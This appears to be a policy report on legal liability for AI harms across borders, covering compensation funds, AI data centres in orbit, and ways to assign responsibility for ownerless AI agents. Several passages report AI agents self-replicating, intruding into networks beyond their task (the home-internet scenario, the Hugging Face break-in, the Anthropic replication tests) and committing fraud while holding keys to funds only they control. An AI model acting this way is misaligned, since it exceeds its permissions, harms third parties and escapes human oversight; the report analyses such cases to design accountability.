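| Ship collision | The shipowner or its insurer, up to a limit | Injuries, damaged ships and cargo | Which ship was involved and whether it was at fault |
| Oil spill | The shipowner or insurer, then the fund | Cleanup bills, lost fishing income | That the oil came from a tanker |

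States can usually be relied on for compensation because they rarely disappear, though they may refuse to pay. Shipping companies disappear more easily, so compulsory insurance matters. Claimants need the least information about the source of a spill when they claim from the oil fund, because a whole industry shares the cost.

### Would this work for harm from AI?

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for ways to compensate people harmed by AI across borders, and draws on systems such as those for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. In one example, a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American open model, and the chatbot gives people wrong health information. The company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

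This example meets two of the requirements, because doctors can assess a patient's injury and the patient knows which chatbot gave the advice. The company may be too small to pay, but compulsory insurance could solve that. Tran notes that insurers have begun offering policies for losses from chatbot errors.

Private insurers do best when they can identify the victims and estimate the losses. Very large accidents may need public money as well. Tran describes how the United States combined the two for nuclear power in 1957, after private companies had been reluctant to build reactors. Operators were strictly liable and had to buy private insurance, which Tran puts at $50–65 million, and the federal government guaranteed additional compensation.

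During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes also compensated people for vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault. These schemes reached people in countries with weak courts or little insurance. That reach would matter for AI too, since people in such countries may use systems built by foreign companies.

Tran is more doubtful about using public money for AI, because private companies develop most of it for profit, whereas vaccines protect everyone. A government guarantee could leave taxpayers with the losses while the companies kept the profits, and it might encourage companies to take more risks. This is a strong objection to a fund that taxpayers finance, but a weaker one to a fund that the industry pays for, like the one for oil. Tran sees a better case for public support where the government is closely involved, for instance because it deploys the system itself.

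An industry fund would still need a fair way to divide the cost. This is easier for oil because authorities can count the tonnes each importer receives, and more oil at sea generally means a greater risk of spills. AI companies could contribute according to their revenue or computing power, but neither reliably measures danger. A small, free model that helps criminals attack hospitals may do more harm than a large one used mostly to write letters, and the small model's developer may have no revenue to contribute.

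Slow, widespread harm would be even harder to compensate. Tran's examples include bias that gradually changes social norms and the loss of reliable public information. The victims are hard to identify, and their individual losses are even harder to establish. A fund could reasonably exclude such harm and start with injuries, damaged property and well-documented financial losses.

States would also have to cooperate, which Tran thinks is difficult while they are competing to develop AI. Tran therefore identifies useful principles, including strict liability and shared funds, without proposing a particular institution. A small group of states could begin, as happened with the oil conventions, but companies might then move to countries that had not joined.

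Even a no-fault fund has to establish what caused the damage. Chemists can often match spilled oil to a tanker's cargo, but investigators may be unable to tell whether an AI agent or a person carried out a cyberattack. A fund could pay without knowing whose agent was responsible, as the oil fund does when a tanker can't be identified, but the victim would still have to show that an AI agent had been involved.

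## Which state's law reaches an AI data centre in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that licenses radio use, authorised SpaceX to deploy Starmind, a system of up to a million satellites carrying AI chips. No official will be able to visit these computers, and people in every country may come to depend on them. If a model running on them harms people in a country that neither launched nor registered the satellites, that country will have to find somebody it can order to stop.

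### What the United States has licensed

The order, DA 26-1273, sets deadlines that SpaceX must meet to keep its licence. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) lists them: one satellite working in its assigned orbit by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full constellation by 2040. If SpaceX only just met the 2038 deadline, it would have to add more than 680 satellites a day for the next two years. By March 2026 it had launched a little over 10,000 Starlink satellites.

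The satellites will normally communicate by laser with the Starlink network. If the lasers fail, operators can use a backup radio link to the ground to check a satellite's condition, track it and send it commands. SpaceX must not interfere with other authorised users of those frequencies and must accept any interference they cause, so the backup link has no protection from interference in an emergency.

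The FCC has settled only part of the disposal plan. It accepted SpaceX's proposals for the two altitude bands below 600 kilometres, where it normally requires satellites to re-enter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. Before using the four higher bands, which start at 686 kilometres, SpaceX must submit a final debris plan. The FCC also deferred SpaceX's request for the option of leaving some old satellites in disposal orbits around the Earth or sending them into orbit around the Sun. This gives the agency considerable leverage, since an illustrative layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed in March, placed 998,240 satellites in the higher bands and none below them.

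The FCC said much less about the computing, only that the satellites can handle large volumes of data for people on the ground, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026). SpaceX must report twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often operators acted to avoid a close approach. None of the conditions GeekRadar describes concerns which models may run on board, or for whom.

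That is understandable, since the FCC is a radio regulator. But Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires continuing supervision of private activities in space, and the US government may have to decide whether that supervision must cover the AI models. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, describes American oversight as split among the FCC, the aviation regulator (which monitors launches) and several other agencies that coordinate poorly.

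The opponents were mostly worried about the satellites themselves. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite company Kuiper, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society between them raised concerns about debris, collisions and harm to astronomy. SpaceX replied that its satellites would occupy only 0.005 per cent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up. That figure is not very reassuring, because collision risk depends on how often paths cross, not on how much room the satellites fill.

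The approval has not ended the dispute. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) reports that Earthjustice, an environmental law group, accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental effects. *Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that opponents in the United States and abroad are seeking ways to overturn the decision. Canada has a particular interest, because the first Starmind satellites would fly just below some of its own.

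### Other projects and doubts about feasibility

China already has a small orbital computing service in regular operation. The Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit* reports that customers of a platform run by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications can submit tasks to computers on satellites, install software on them and receive the results. More than 100 users had made hundreds of requests by September 2026. Google is studying solar-powered satellites with AI processors in Project Suncatcher, and the American company Starcloud is developing orbital data centres. The FCC is still reviewing other applications.

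SpaceX told investors in May 2026 that it might deploy its first orbital data centres as early as 2028, after trials on a new generation of Starlink satellites. It is uncertain whether large-scale computing in orbit will work. Chips produce a lot of heat, which a satellite has to radiate into space because there is no air or water to carry it away. Tokos cites a calculation that a single orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators, about 20 hectares. Unfiltered sunlight also damages the radiators, and repairs are difficult.

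The calculation counts more against plans for one enormous station than against Starmind, which would spread the heat over many satellites. Each would be 70 to 75 metres across, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Cost may be the greater obstacle, because SpaceX would have to launch replacements for satellites that fail, whereas a technician in Virginia can swap a broken server in minutes. The legal problem would arise with far fewer than a million satellites, since a few hundred could run a model that many hospitals use.

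### Insulin doses in Brazil

Suppose that in 2036 a Brazilian hospital group uses an AI model to set insulin doses. The model belongs to an American developer, which rents computing on Starmind satellites that the United States has registered. After an update, the model recommends far too much insulin. Several patients die, and the records of thousands of others leak.

Brazil can apply its own law because the patients were harmed on its territory. How it can enforce that law depends on what it wants to achieve.

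| Aim | What Brazil can do by itself | What it needs others to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from setting doses | Order the hospitals to switch it off and ban its use | Withdraw it from the satellites |
| Cut the link | Block the service in Brazil and cancel SpaceX's permits there | Disconnect the model everywhere |
| Obtain records | Demand them from the hospitals, and from companies with assets in Brazil | Hand over records held in the United States or in orbit |
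| Destroy the hardware | Nothing lawful | Steer the satellites into the atmosphere |

The order to the hospitals is the quickest remedy, because they are in Brazil and can go back to setting doses by hand within minutes. Brazil can also put pressure on SpaceX or the developer to obey an order if the company has staff, customers or money in the country. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge froze Starlink's bank accounts in Brazil over fines that X, another of Elon Musk's companies, had not paid. Starlink at first refused the court's order to block X for its Brazilian customers, but complied within days.

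If the developer has nothing in Brazil, the Brazilian court has to ask American courts for help. That may take months, but it would take just as long if the model ran in Virginia instead of in orbit.

If Brazil cut the link, people there could still reach the model over the ordinary internet unless Brazil blocked that too, because Starmind's traffic will pass by laser to Starlink and can come down at a ground station in another country. Cancelling Starlink's permits would also disconnect remote villages that have never used the model. Jamming the backup radio would leave the laser traffic untouched and make it harder for SpaceX to control a satellite in trouble.

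Moving the records into orbit does not protect them from American courts. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, companies that are subject to American jurisdiction and provide communications or remote computing must hand over customer data they control, wherever they store it. Brazil could ask the American authorities to use that power on its behalf. It should ask early, because any records that haven't been copied will be lost if the satellite burns up on re-entry.

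Destroying satellites would accomplish little, since the developer could run the same model on the next ones to pass overhead, or on the ground. A court would do better to order the companies to delete the faulty version, though it would then have to decide whether to believe that they had done so. American marshals can remove servers from a data centre in Virginia, but even they depend on the operator's staff to carry out an order against servers in orbit. If the staff refused, the marshals could occupy the control room, but they would need to know how to operate the equipment.

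Orbit therefore changes the United States' position more than Brazil's, because Brazilian police could not have seized a server in Virginia either. Brazil does lose the option of requiring the computers to be on its own soil, unless it bans hospitals from using orbital services.

### What is unclear and what is only hard to enforce

If the hospital was careless, Brazilian negligence law applies to it. The same law applies to the developer if it was careless, since courts in many countries decide injury claims under the law of the place where the injury happened, not where the computer was. The law is clear, though collecting the money from a developer with no Brazilian assets may be difficult.

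It is unclear whether the United States itself would have to pay. The rule that launching states are absolutely liable for damage on the ground might, if read literally, cover patients who died because of a calculation made aboard a satellite. Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026), in *In orbit*, point out that the space treaties were designed for physical damage, not for the losses a data centre is most likely to cause, such as leaked records or interrupted service. A tribunal would probably reject the literal reading, because it would make the American government owe compensation for a bad dose calculated at 550 kilometres but not for the same dose calculated in Virginia.

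A claim under Article VI would also be uncertain. Operating the satellites is plainly an American activity in space, but it is less clear that a customer's medical software is part of that activity merely because it runs on them. Even if it is, Brazil would still have to identify an international obligation that the faulty advice had breached.

European data protection law restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Union. Lupi and de Sá e Frade write that if a hospital has a Lisbon patient's records processed on a satellite registered in the United States, it must consider whether it has made such a transfer. If it has, it may need safeguards such as approved contract terms, which they think could be hard to apply to automated real-time processing.

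These two kinds of problem need different solutions. Legislators can settle whether sending data to a satellite counts as exporting it, and a regulator in Lisbon could then fine a hospital that broke the rule. But a clearer definition would not help Brazil collect from a company that keeps all its money elsewhere. Brazil would need a treaty on enforcing judgments, or a deposit that the company must pay before doing business in the country.

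### The argument that orbit is a legal vacuum

The lawyer Vishal Sharma is much more pessimistic in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), calling orbital servers "Legal Ghost Ships" beyond the reach of any democratic audit or subpoena. Sharma argues that a court on Earth cannot seize such a server, no regulator can board it, and the launching state has no treaty obligation to enforce another country's privacy law. Companies could then run the most powerful models where governments cannot shut them down, and poorer countries would depend on infrastructure they have no say in.

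Those three observations are correct, but they do not amount to a legal vacuum. Courts address subpoenas to people and companies, and SpaceX has its factories, engineers and bank accounts on the ground. The United States has no general duty to enforce Brazilian privacy law even against a server in Virginia. Sharma's point about dependence is stronger. Brazil can punish SpaceX for what has happened, but it may hesitate to cut off its hospitals' access to Starmind if they have come to rely on it.

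The law firm Jones Walker makes a narrower criticism, that the treaties were not written for commercial satellite constellations that make their own decisions. This is fair to say of the treaties, but it leaves out national law, which mostly determines liability when a company on Earth injures somebody.

The best evidence for a gap comes from SpaceX's filing. Opponents wanted the FCC to review Starmind under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions. SpaceX answered that the Act does not apply to activities with effects outside the United States, "including operations solely in space". The FCC had proposed to exclude space operations on similar grounds. According to Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026), the licence waives further environmental review by the agency.

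So a satellite can be under American jurisdiction while a particular American law does not apply to it. Congress could close this gap, as it did for patents in 1990. Since then, an invention used aboard a space object under American jurisdiction has generally counted as used within the United States. Congress has passed no equivalent general rule for AI or personal data.

### The digital flag state

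Joseph Yaffe, an executive at the space company Aetherflux, wants regulators to fill this kind of gap by interpreting Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty. He argues in Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026) that the state of registry's jurisdiction under the article should expressly cover the data and software on board as well as the hardware.

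In one example, an American bank sends its fraud-detection model to a cluster of satellites, which pass over a country under American sanctions twenty minutes later. On a cautious reading of export rules, the bank might have exported the model to that country, even though nobody there could access it. Because the service might become illegal in this way several times an hour, the bank's risk officers could hardly approve it.

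Yaffe proposes that, for privacy and export rules, a satellite licensed in the United States should count as American soil wherever it is, as long as its hardware keeps foreigners out. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data leaves or returns to Earth, not to satellites passing overhead. To qualify, an operator would have to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

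The argument about overflight is convincing. No state has sovereignty over orbit, a satellite crosses dozens of countries a day, and the people underneath are no worse off because a bank's data is above them. Treating the satellite as American soil would also answer the question about the patient in Lisbon. The hospital would be sending records to the United States, so the usual European safeguards would apply.

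The claim that data in orbit should be subject only to the law of the satellite's flag state is a problem because modern data-protection laws often depend on where people are rather than where their data is processed. The European regulation, for example, can apply to a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever it processes their data. Brazil's law is similar. Neither law is likely to stop applying because data is processed in orbit for a few seconds, and a Brazilian patient could reasonably object if Brazil's did.

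At sea, too, a flag state's exclusive jurisdiction over a ship has never prevented other countries from regulating what the shipowner sells in their ports. Brazil could accept that American law applies aboard a Starmind satellite and still fine the developer for what it did to Brazilian patients. A digital flag state rule would be a modest and useful clarification if it left out the word "only", which would let companies escape a strict law by choosing where to register.

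### Choosing a lenient registry

Muhammad Rabeet Ali of the University of London calls this danger "orbital regulatory arbitrage". Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026) outlines Ali's argument. The space treaties were written for a few states launching a few objects for public purposes. Orbital data centres move the storage and processing of data, which governments are anxious to control, to a place with no territorial sovereign. The choice of registry, rather than the users' location, could then determine which law governs the data.

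Shipowners have long used flags of convenience to choose which country's law governs their ships. This is harder with satellites, because only a launching state may register one, so a company cannot simply apply to whichever country charges least. But it could set up a subsidiary in a lenient country to order the launch. On the usual understanding, that country would then have procured the launch, making it a launching state that could register the satellites.

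A small country would have one good reason to refuse to register the satellites, because as a launching state it would have to pay for any damage they caused on the ground. A country that would gladly register an office might hesitate to register thousands of satellites that will all eventually fall out of orbit. But this liability doesn't depend on the quality of the computing. A country that trusted the satellites to burn up harmlessly, and had good insurance, could earn fees from operators while ignoring how their models affected people abroad.

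Ali proposes requiring a genuine link between a satellite and its state of registry. The law of the sea requires such a link for ships, but the rule has little effect because other states must still recognise a ship's flag when the link is missing. A similar rule in space would probably have as little effect. It would help more if a missing link had a consequence, such as states refusing to let their hospitals and banks buy computing from the satellite.

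The draft EU Space Act takes a similar approach. According to Lupi and de Sá e Frade, the current text would let companies that do the first processing of data from space supply it in the EU only if it came from space objects in the Union's registry. The draft is still changing, and it is aimed mainly at data such as satellite images, so it may not cover a Portuguese hospital's records sent to a satellite and back. Ali draws on Pakistan's emerging rules for foreign satellite broadband, another case of a government regulating a service from satellites it did not launch.

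Ali also wants conflict-of-law rules for data processed in orbit, which would tell courts whose law to apply when several states have a claim. Such rules would add little in the case of the insulin overdoses, since the place of injury already determines which law applies. They would be more useful in a dispute over lost files between a customer in one country and an operator in another, if the contract did not specify the governing law.

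Ali also proposes a compensation fund that covers more than physical damage. It could pay the Brazilians whose records leaked, who probably get nothing under the Liability Convention. But it is hard to see why patients harmed by a faulty computer in orbit should have a fund when patients harmed by an identical computer in Virginia have none. A fund for falling debris belongs in space law, but any fund that AI companies pay into for harm done by their models should cover those models wherever they run.

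Ali's remaining ideas are to limit how much of an orbit one constellation may occupy and to set common standards for re-entry. They concern the satellites, not the data, and would matter a good deal to Canada.

### What would put an orbital data centre out of reach

The law can easily reach Starmind through its operator, one of the most valuable companies in the world. The United States can fine the company, search its offices or refuse its next launch, and other states can exclude it from their markets. The American government might protect the company from those other states, but they would face the same political problem with a data centre in Texas.

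Brazil would have much less power over a company that had registered its satellites in a country that did not scrutinise them, put its control room and ground stations in countries that ignored foreign courts, and kept no staff or money anywhere else. Brazil could still ban its own hospitals from using the service and try to block it, but it could not obtain the records, make anyone delete the model or collect a fine.

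All three conditions have to hold. If the company had a lenient registry but its engineers worked in California, an American judge could order them to shut the model down. If its only ground stations were in uncooperative countries but it banked in London, a British court could freeze the account. If the satellites were registered in the United States but everything else was out of reach, the United States would have the legal right to control them but no access to a control room. It might have to try to take command of them by radio, which would be difficult if the company had encrypted the link.

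Such an operator would still have to buy chips and find a rocket. Laser links between satellites would let it operate with very few ground stations, but its computers would wear out, and replacing them would require another launch. The country that provides the launch site has the best opportunity to intervene, and a strong reason to do so, because it remains a launching state for as long as the satellites exist. Before the launch, that country can ask where the control room is, who owns the company and which court's orders the company has agreed to obey.

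## Assigning responsibility for AI agents with no known owner

Unlike an orbital data centre, an AI agent doesn't have to pass through a launch site, and there may be nobody operating it.

The rules for space, the sea and Antarctica all connect a state to something identifiable, such as a satellite, a ship or an expedition. Unlike a ship, software can run in several countries at the same time, move between them in seconds and leave copies behind. A government that wants to know which state answers for an AI agent may first have to work out which software counts as that agent.

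In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine how assigning responsibility for AI agents might go wrong in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built by other companies, and together they connect the house to nearby networks, including a defence contractor's. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

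Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which links an agent's actions to a human whom a court can hold to account, from "thick" identification, which tells one agent from another so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. Thick identification is much harder because copies may share the same goals, agents from rival companies may work as one, and an agent may gradually change until little of the original remains.

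### Hidden, gone or never there

Sometimes an agent has a principal who is hiding. This is mainly a detection problem, which investigators may solve. In July 2026, agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) note that investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI, but warn that a malicious operator could hide better.

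Avoiding tax is another reason to hide ownership of an AI agent. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes an automated tax-filing service with no traceable owner. If the service paid no tax on its own income, it could undercut its competitors and perhaps drive them out. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan cites, thinks anyone who could renounce ownership of an agent and keep using it would be tempted to do so to avoid tax.

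In other cases the principal was a person who has died or a company that has dissolved. Fagan's example is an automated newsletter that collects articles, sends them to subscribers and takes their payments. If the record of its owner disappeared, the software would keep running.

Someone might also set up an agent to act on its own behalf. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such an agent as having no accountable principal "by design", and one that outlives its principal as having none "by circumstance". The first kind of agent still had a creator who chose to release it, and a court can judge that choice if the creator is alive and identifiable.

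The connection to a human choice becomes weaker when agents create other agents without being instructed to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the AI company Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines on a network in four out of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result is little evidence of how the model would fare against a well-defended network. But each generation left notes for the next, and later generations were better at setting themselves up on new hardware. After several generations, an agent might have little connection to anything a person had decided to run.

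### A fraud after the programmer's death

Suppose a programmer in Finland writes an agent that books mountain cabins for tourists. It rents servers in Finland and Singapore, runs a copy of itself on each, and pays for them from its commission. The programmer dies. Two years later the agent starts selling stays in cabins that do not exist, and customers in Mexico lose $400,000. A payment company holds $150,000 of this in an account still in the programmer's name. The other $250,000 is in a cryptocurrency wallet, and only the agent has the key.

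Mexico can apply its law to the fraud because the customers lost their money there, but its prosecutors cannot charge a dead programmer. The customers could claim against the programmer's estate if the heirs have not already spent it. They would probably have to show that the programmer was careless, for example by giving the agent no end date and telling nobody it existed.

Finland and Singapore can each order the hosting company in their territory to shut down the agent's server, and the payment company can freeze the account. Investigators cannot access the wallet unless they find its key, which may be on the servers, so they should copy the servers before anyone switches them off. The agent will keep running if it has already rented a third server elsewhere.

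Existing law can therefore do quite a lot once the authorities have found the servers, but it is less effective at stopping the agent before the fraud or giving the customers someone to sue afterwards.

### Who owns the agent now?

Fagan would use two old rules of property law to find an owner for an orphaned agent. Under one, accession, whoever owns a thing also owns what it produces, as a farmer owns a cow's calf. If investigators can trace the agent to a programmer who has died, the programmer's heirs would own the agent, its copies and its lawful earnings.

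If nobody can trace an agent's owner, Fagan would assign ownership based on where the software is. An agent on a physical server that only one person or company uses would belong to that user. In the cloud, where a hosting company rents the same machines to thousands of customers, Fagan prefers first possession, under which the agent would go to whoever first gained decrypted access and took custody of it. The purpose is economic, since a new owner would pay the taxes and invest in improving the software.

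Probably no one would want to own the cabin-booking agent, because they would have to deal with its many angry customers. For agents that cost more to own than they earn, Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty to whoever captures them. A legislature could also limit the new owner's liability for earlier frauds to the money the agent holds, and make the owner fully liable for anything the agent does afterwards. That protection would have to exclude the programmer's friends and business partners, who could otherwise let the agent steal and then claim it without being fully liable for the thefts.

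Rewarding the first person to gain access also rewards breaking in. Someone looking for ownerless agents might capture one whose owner was only temporarily away. Requiring a court order first would prevent most such mistakes, but it would also slow the capture of a dangerous agent.

Copies also make first possession work less well for an AI agent than for a fox or a shipwreck, which only one person can have. If one person captured the copy in Finland and another captured the copy in Singapore, neither could stop the other's copy, and it would be unclear which of them owed the Mexican customers anything.

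### Registration and permission that expires

Blycha and colleagues would rather prevent agents from ending up without a known owner. Under their proposed system, an identified person or company registers an agent before it acts. The public record does not name the owner, but the registrar knows who it is. The owner sets limits, such as a maximum payment, in a document that software can read. A program separate from the agent checks each significant action against those limits, then allows it, refuses it or refers it elsewhere, for example to a person. The agent must also show a digital credential to the companies it deals with, and their software checks that the credential is valid.

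An agent set up to act for itself could not register, because "ambiguous ownership is not a permissible registry state". An agent that lost its owner would lose its authority when its credential expired or when it failed to report as required. Participating companies would then refuse to deal with it.

Suppose the Finnish programmer had registered the agent with a credential that expired every 90 days unless the programmer renewed it. The payment company and both hosts would have stopped serving the agent within 90 days of the programmer's death, long before it defrauded anyone. If the fraud had happened within those 90 days, the registrar could have told the customers whose estate to sue.

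Expiring credentials work only if a living person has to renew them. An agent that reports every day to another program, which replies automatically, could go on for years after everyone involved had died. How long each credential lasts also matters. A stray agent with a one-week credential may be able to trade for a week, but a credential that expires every hour could shut down a hospital's agent because its owner was asleep.

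Each copy of an agent would need its own registration and a credential derived from the original's, so cancelling the original's credential would also disable the copies. An agent could still copy an open model onto a machine outside the system. Blycha and colleagues accept that they cannot prevent this and can only limit what such a copy obtains from participating companies. They also say their strongest claims about preventing failures are design claims that still need a formal specification, and they have not yet run the simulations meant to show how much harm the system would prevent.

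Registration by itself does not provide any money for victims. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, deals with this through three levels of registration:

| Level | What the owner provides or receives |
|---|---|
| Basic | A unique identifier for the agent |
| Standard | A fuller legal record of the agent, in return for legal protections |
| Full | A surety bond, and a contract readable by both people and software for settling disputes |

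The bond is the useful part for an orphaned agent because it remains available after the owner dies. With a $100,000 bond, the Mexican customers could recover $250,000 in total, including the money in the payment account.

Werbach would limit the liability of owners who register, to encourage them to do so. Courts could still "pierce the veil", which means disregarding that limit and holding the owner personally liable. Werbach expects registration to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, without a government mandate. That may well happen among reputable businesses, but someone planning a fraud has no reason to post a bond, so a voluntary system would mostly miss the agents with hidden principals.

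Hadfield and colleagues describe a lighter design from a workshop held in August 2026. An agent would carry a pseudonymous identifier, like a licence plate, and a registry would reveal its principal when there was good reason. This protects privacy and would need no new law. But companies dealing with an agent could choose whether to check its identifier, so the cabin customers would be safer only if the payment company had checked it. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents could have to provide more information before doing riskier things, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips.

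### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its human owners would have to identify themselves, and a sale would take effect only once it was on the public record.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same authors, explains that the government would issue each A-corp a secure digital key. The agent holding the key could spend the company's money and sign its contracts. It could also give other agents narrower permissions, for instance to look at network settings or to spend up to $100. A bank would check the permission without having to decide whether it was dealing with the same agent as yesterday. Whatever an agent did with a valid permission would count as the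 company's act, so the company could not blame a rogue copy.

If the Finnish programmer had put the agent in an A-corp, the heirs would have inherited the company. The Mexican customers could sue it, and a court could seize its account and any prepaid computing time. The heirs would normally lose no more than the company was worth, though a court might hold them personally liable if someone had used the company to conceal fraud or had left it with too little money. If the agent had moved the $250,000 to a wallet outside the company, a judgment against the company would not give the customers access to it.

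The A-corp is also meant to influence the agents. Arbel and colleagues reason that an agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal is, and a company that breaks the law may lose both. The agent in charge therefore has a reason to obey the law and to give important permissions only to agents that share its goals. Companies whose agents work against each other will tend to run out of money. This doesn't require the agents to be conscious or to care about the law.

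The reasoning is fairly persuasive for a business with large assets and years of work ahead of it. It is much weaker for an A-corp that holds $1,000 and can make $400,000 from one fraud. Blycha and colleagues also regard it as an open empirical question whether legal consequences change agents' behaviour at all.

Some governments are already considering companies of this kind. On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies". Such a company would have to declare its automation in its charter, include "Automatizada" in its name and pay from its own assets for harm its agents caused. Arbel and colleagues like the payment rule. But they object that the bill has no registry of keys and does not require owners to identify themselves, so victims may not be able to tell which company's agent harmed them. Hadfield and colleagues report that Delaware introduced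 a similar proposal in July.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the Argentine plan, warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that it is better for them to have names and assets that courts can reach. This answers the problem of anonymous fraud well, but it does less to address Harari's worry about power, because an A-corp could become extremely rich while obeying every rule.

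Hadfield and colleagues also doubt that agents need legal personhood, since existing negligence, property and company law may be enough to hold people accountable. They worry that owners would use personhood to shift liability onto their agents. In the cabin fraud, though, an A-corp would have helped the customers, because the owner most likely to benefit from shifting liability was already dead.

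### Legal status for an agent nobody owns

An A-corp must have a human owner, so it can't be used for an agent that never had one. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that society needs ways to deal with agents even when no owner exists or can be found. They suggest that the law could treat such an agent as a person for certain purposes. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it likes. An agent could be sued and penalized without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

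Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an AI agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software, much as courts arrest ships. Maritime law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself, which helps when the owner is abroad or behind several shell companies. If the owner does not come to court and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship. Leibo and colleagues also point out that New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious.

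The agent would need what they call an address, a stable identity through which others can contact it and hold it to its duties. An official registry could supply this identity, or it could be cryptographic. The Mexican customers would then sue the agent under that identity, and the court would have to appoint someone to represent the agent. If the customers won, they could ask for the $150,000 in the payment account and anything else investigators found.

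A court could freeze the account and shut down the servers without treating the agent as a legal person. Legal personhood would mainly provide a defendant, which could make it easier to divide the money fairly among the customers and to ask courts in Finland and Singapore to recognise the result.

Arrest and sale would work less well against an AI agent than against a ship. Arresting a ship stops it, selling it raises money, and the threat of a sale often brings the owner to court. Arresting the copy of the agent in Finland would leave the one in Singapore running. If the programmer built the agent from free software, nobody may want to buy it, and no owner will come to court to reclaim it.

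Another risk is that people would release agents as independent persons to avoid answering for them. A default status should therefore add to the creator's liability rather than replace it. It need not include a right to keep operating, since a court that could hear a claim against an agent but not order it switched off would be in a worse position than it is now.

The approaches would lead to rather different results in the cabin case.

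| Approach | Whom the customers could sue | What a court could seize | What might continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | The programmer's estate | The payment account and the servers | Copies in other countries |
| Capture by a new owner | The new owner, mainly for later frauds | Whatever the new owner took over | The agent, under new control, and any copies nobody captured |
| Registration | The estate, which the registrar could identify | The payment account and any bond | Unregistered copies, without access to participating companies |
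| A-corp | The company | Everything the company owns | The company, if it can pay, and copies outside it |
| Legal status | The agent | Any of its assets that investigators find | Copies the court cannot reach |

Only registration with a short credential is likely to have prevented the fraud. An A-corp would give the customers the clearest defendant. A government could require both and reserve legal status for agents that had escaped these requirements. Under any of these approaches, nobody could recover the $250,000 in the wallet without the key.

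### What happens when registries compete

Blycha and colleagues compare their registry to the registration of ships, companies and cars, which ensures that someone is answerable before the activity starts. Ships are the less encouraging comparison, because flag-of-convenience states attract business by charging less and asking fewer questions. Argentina and Delaware could do the same if both registered companies run by AI. Requiring a genuine link between the agent and its registry would probably achieve as little as the same requirement has for ships.

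Company registers already have this problem, since people can form a limited liability company in Delaware or Wyoming without naming its owners, according to the notes to *How to Count AIs*. As of January 2026, federal rules exempted companies created in the United States from reporting their owners. The A-corp would therefore require much more openness about ownership than American law does for ordinary companies. Even then, the registered owner might be someone paid to lend their name.

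Banks and hosting companies have an advantage over a state dealing with a foreign-flagged ship, because they can refuse an agent even if a registry has approved it. Banks could agree on a list of registries they trust and refuse agents from the others.

However, service providers have to be willing to refuse unregistered agents. A ship without a flag loses much of its protection from foreign warships, but an unregistered agent loses only the services that others deny it. If the payment company and both hosts had ignored registration, the cabin-booking agent would have kept operating as before. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of their system grow with the share of agents that register.

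A hosting company has little reason to turn away a customer who pays on time, so governments would probably have to fine hosts that rented to unregistered agents, and hosts would have to check who was behind each account. Hadfield and colleagues consider such checks burdensome if they apply across the whole economy. Checks would be more manageable if they applied only to companies that rent out large numbers of AI chips, because there are fewer such companies, but they would miss small models run on home computers.

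Cryptocurrency gives an excluded agent another way to earn and spend. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train their agents to avoid it unless a human explicitly tells them otherwise. Such training might have stopped the cabin-booking agent from opening its wallet, if the programmer had used a commercial model and not retrained it. An agent running on hijacked devices would not need a host's permission, so banks could reduce its income but not shut it down.

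### What states owe when there is no owner

Finland and Singapore can switch off the servers on their territory without knowing who owns the agent. It is less certain whether international law requires them to. The duty of due diligence may oblige a state to take reasonable steps once it knows that someone is using its territory to cause serious harm abroad, but a cabin-booking fraud might not be serious enough.

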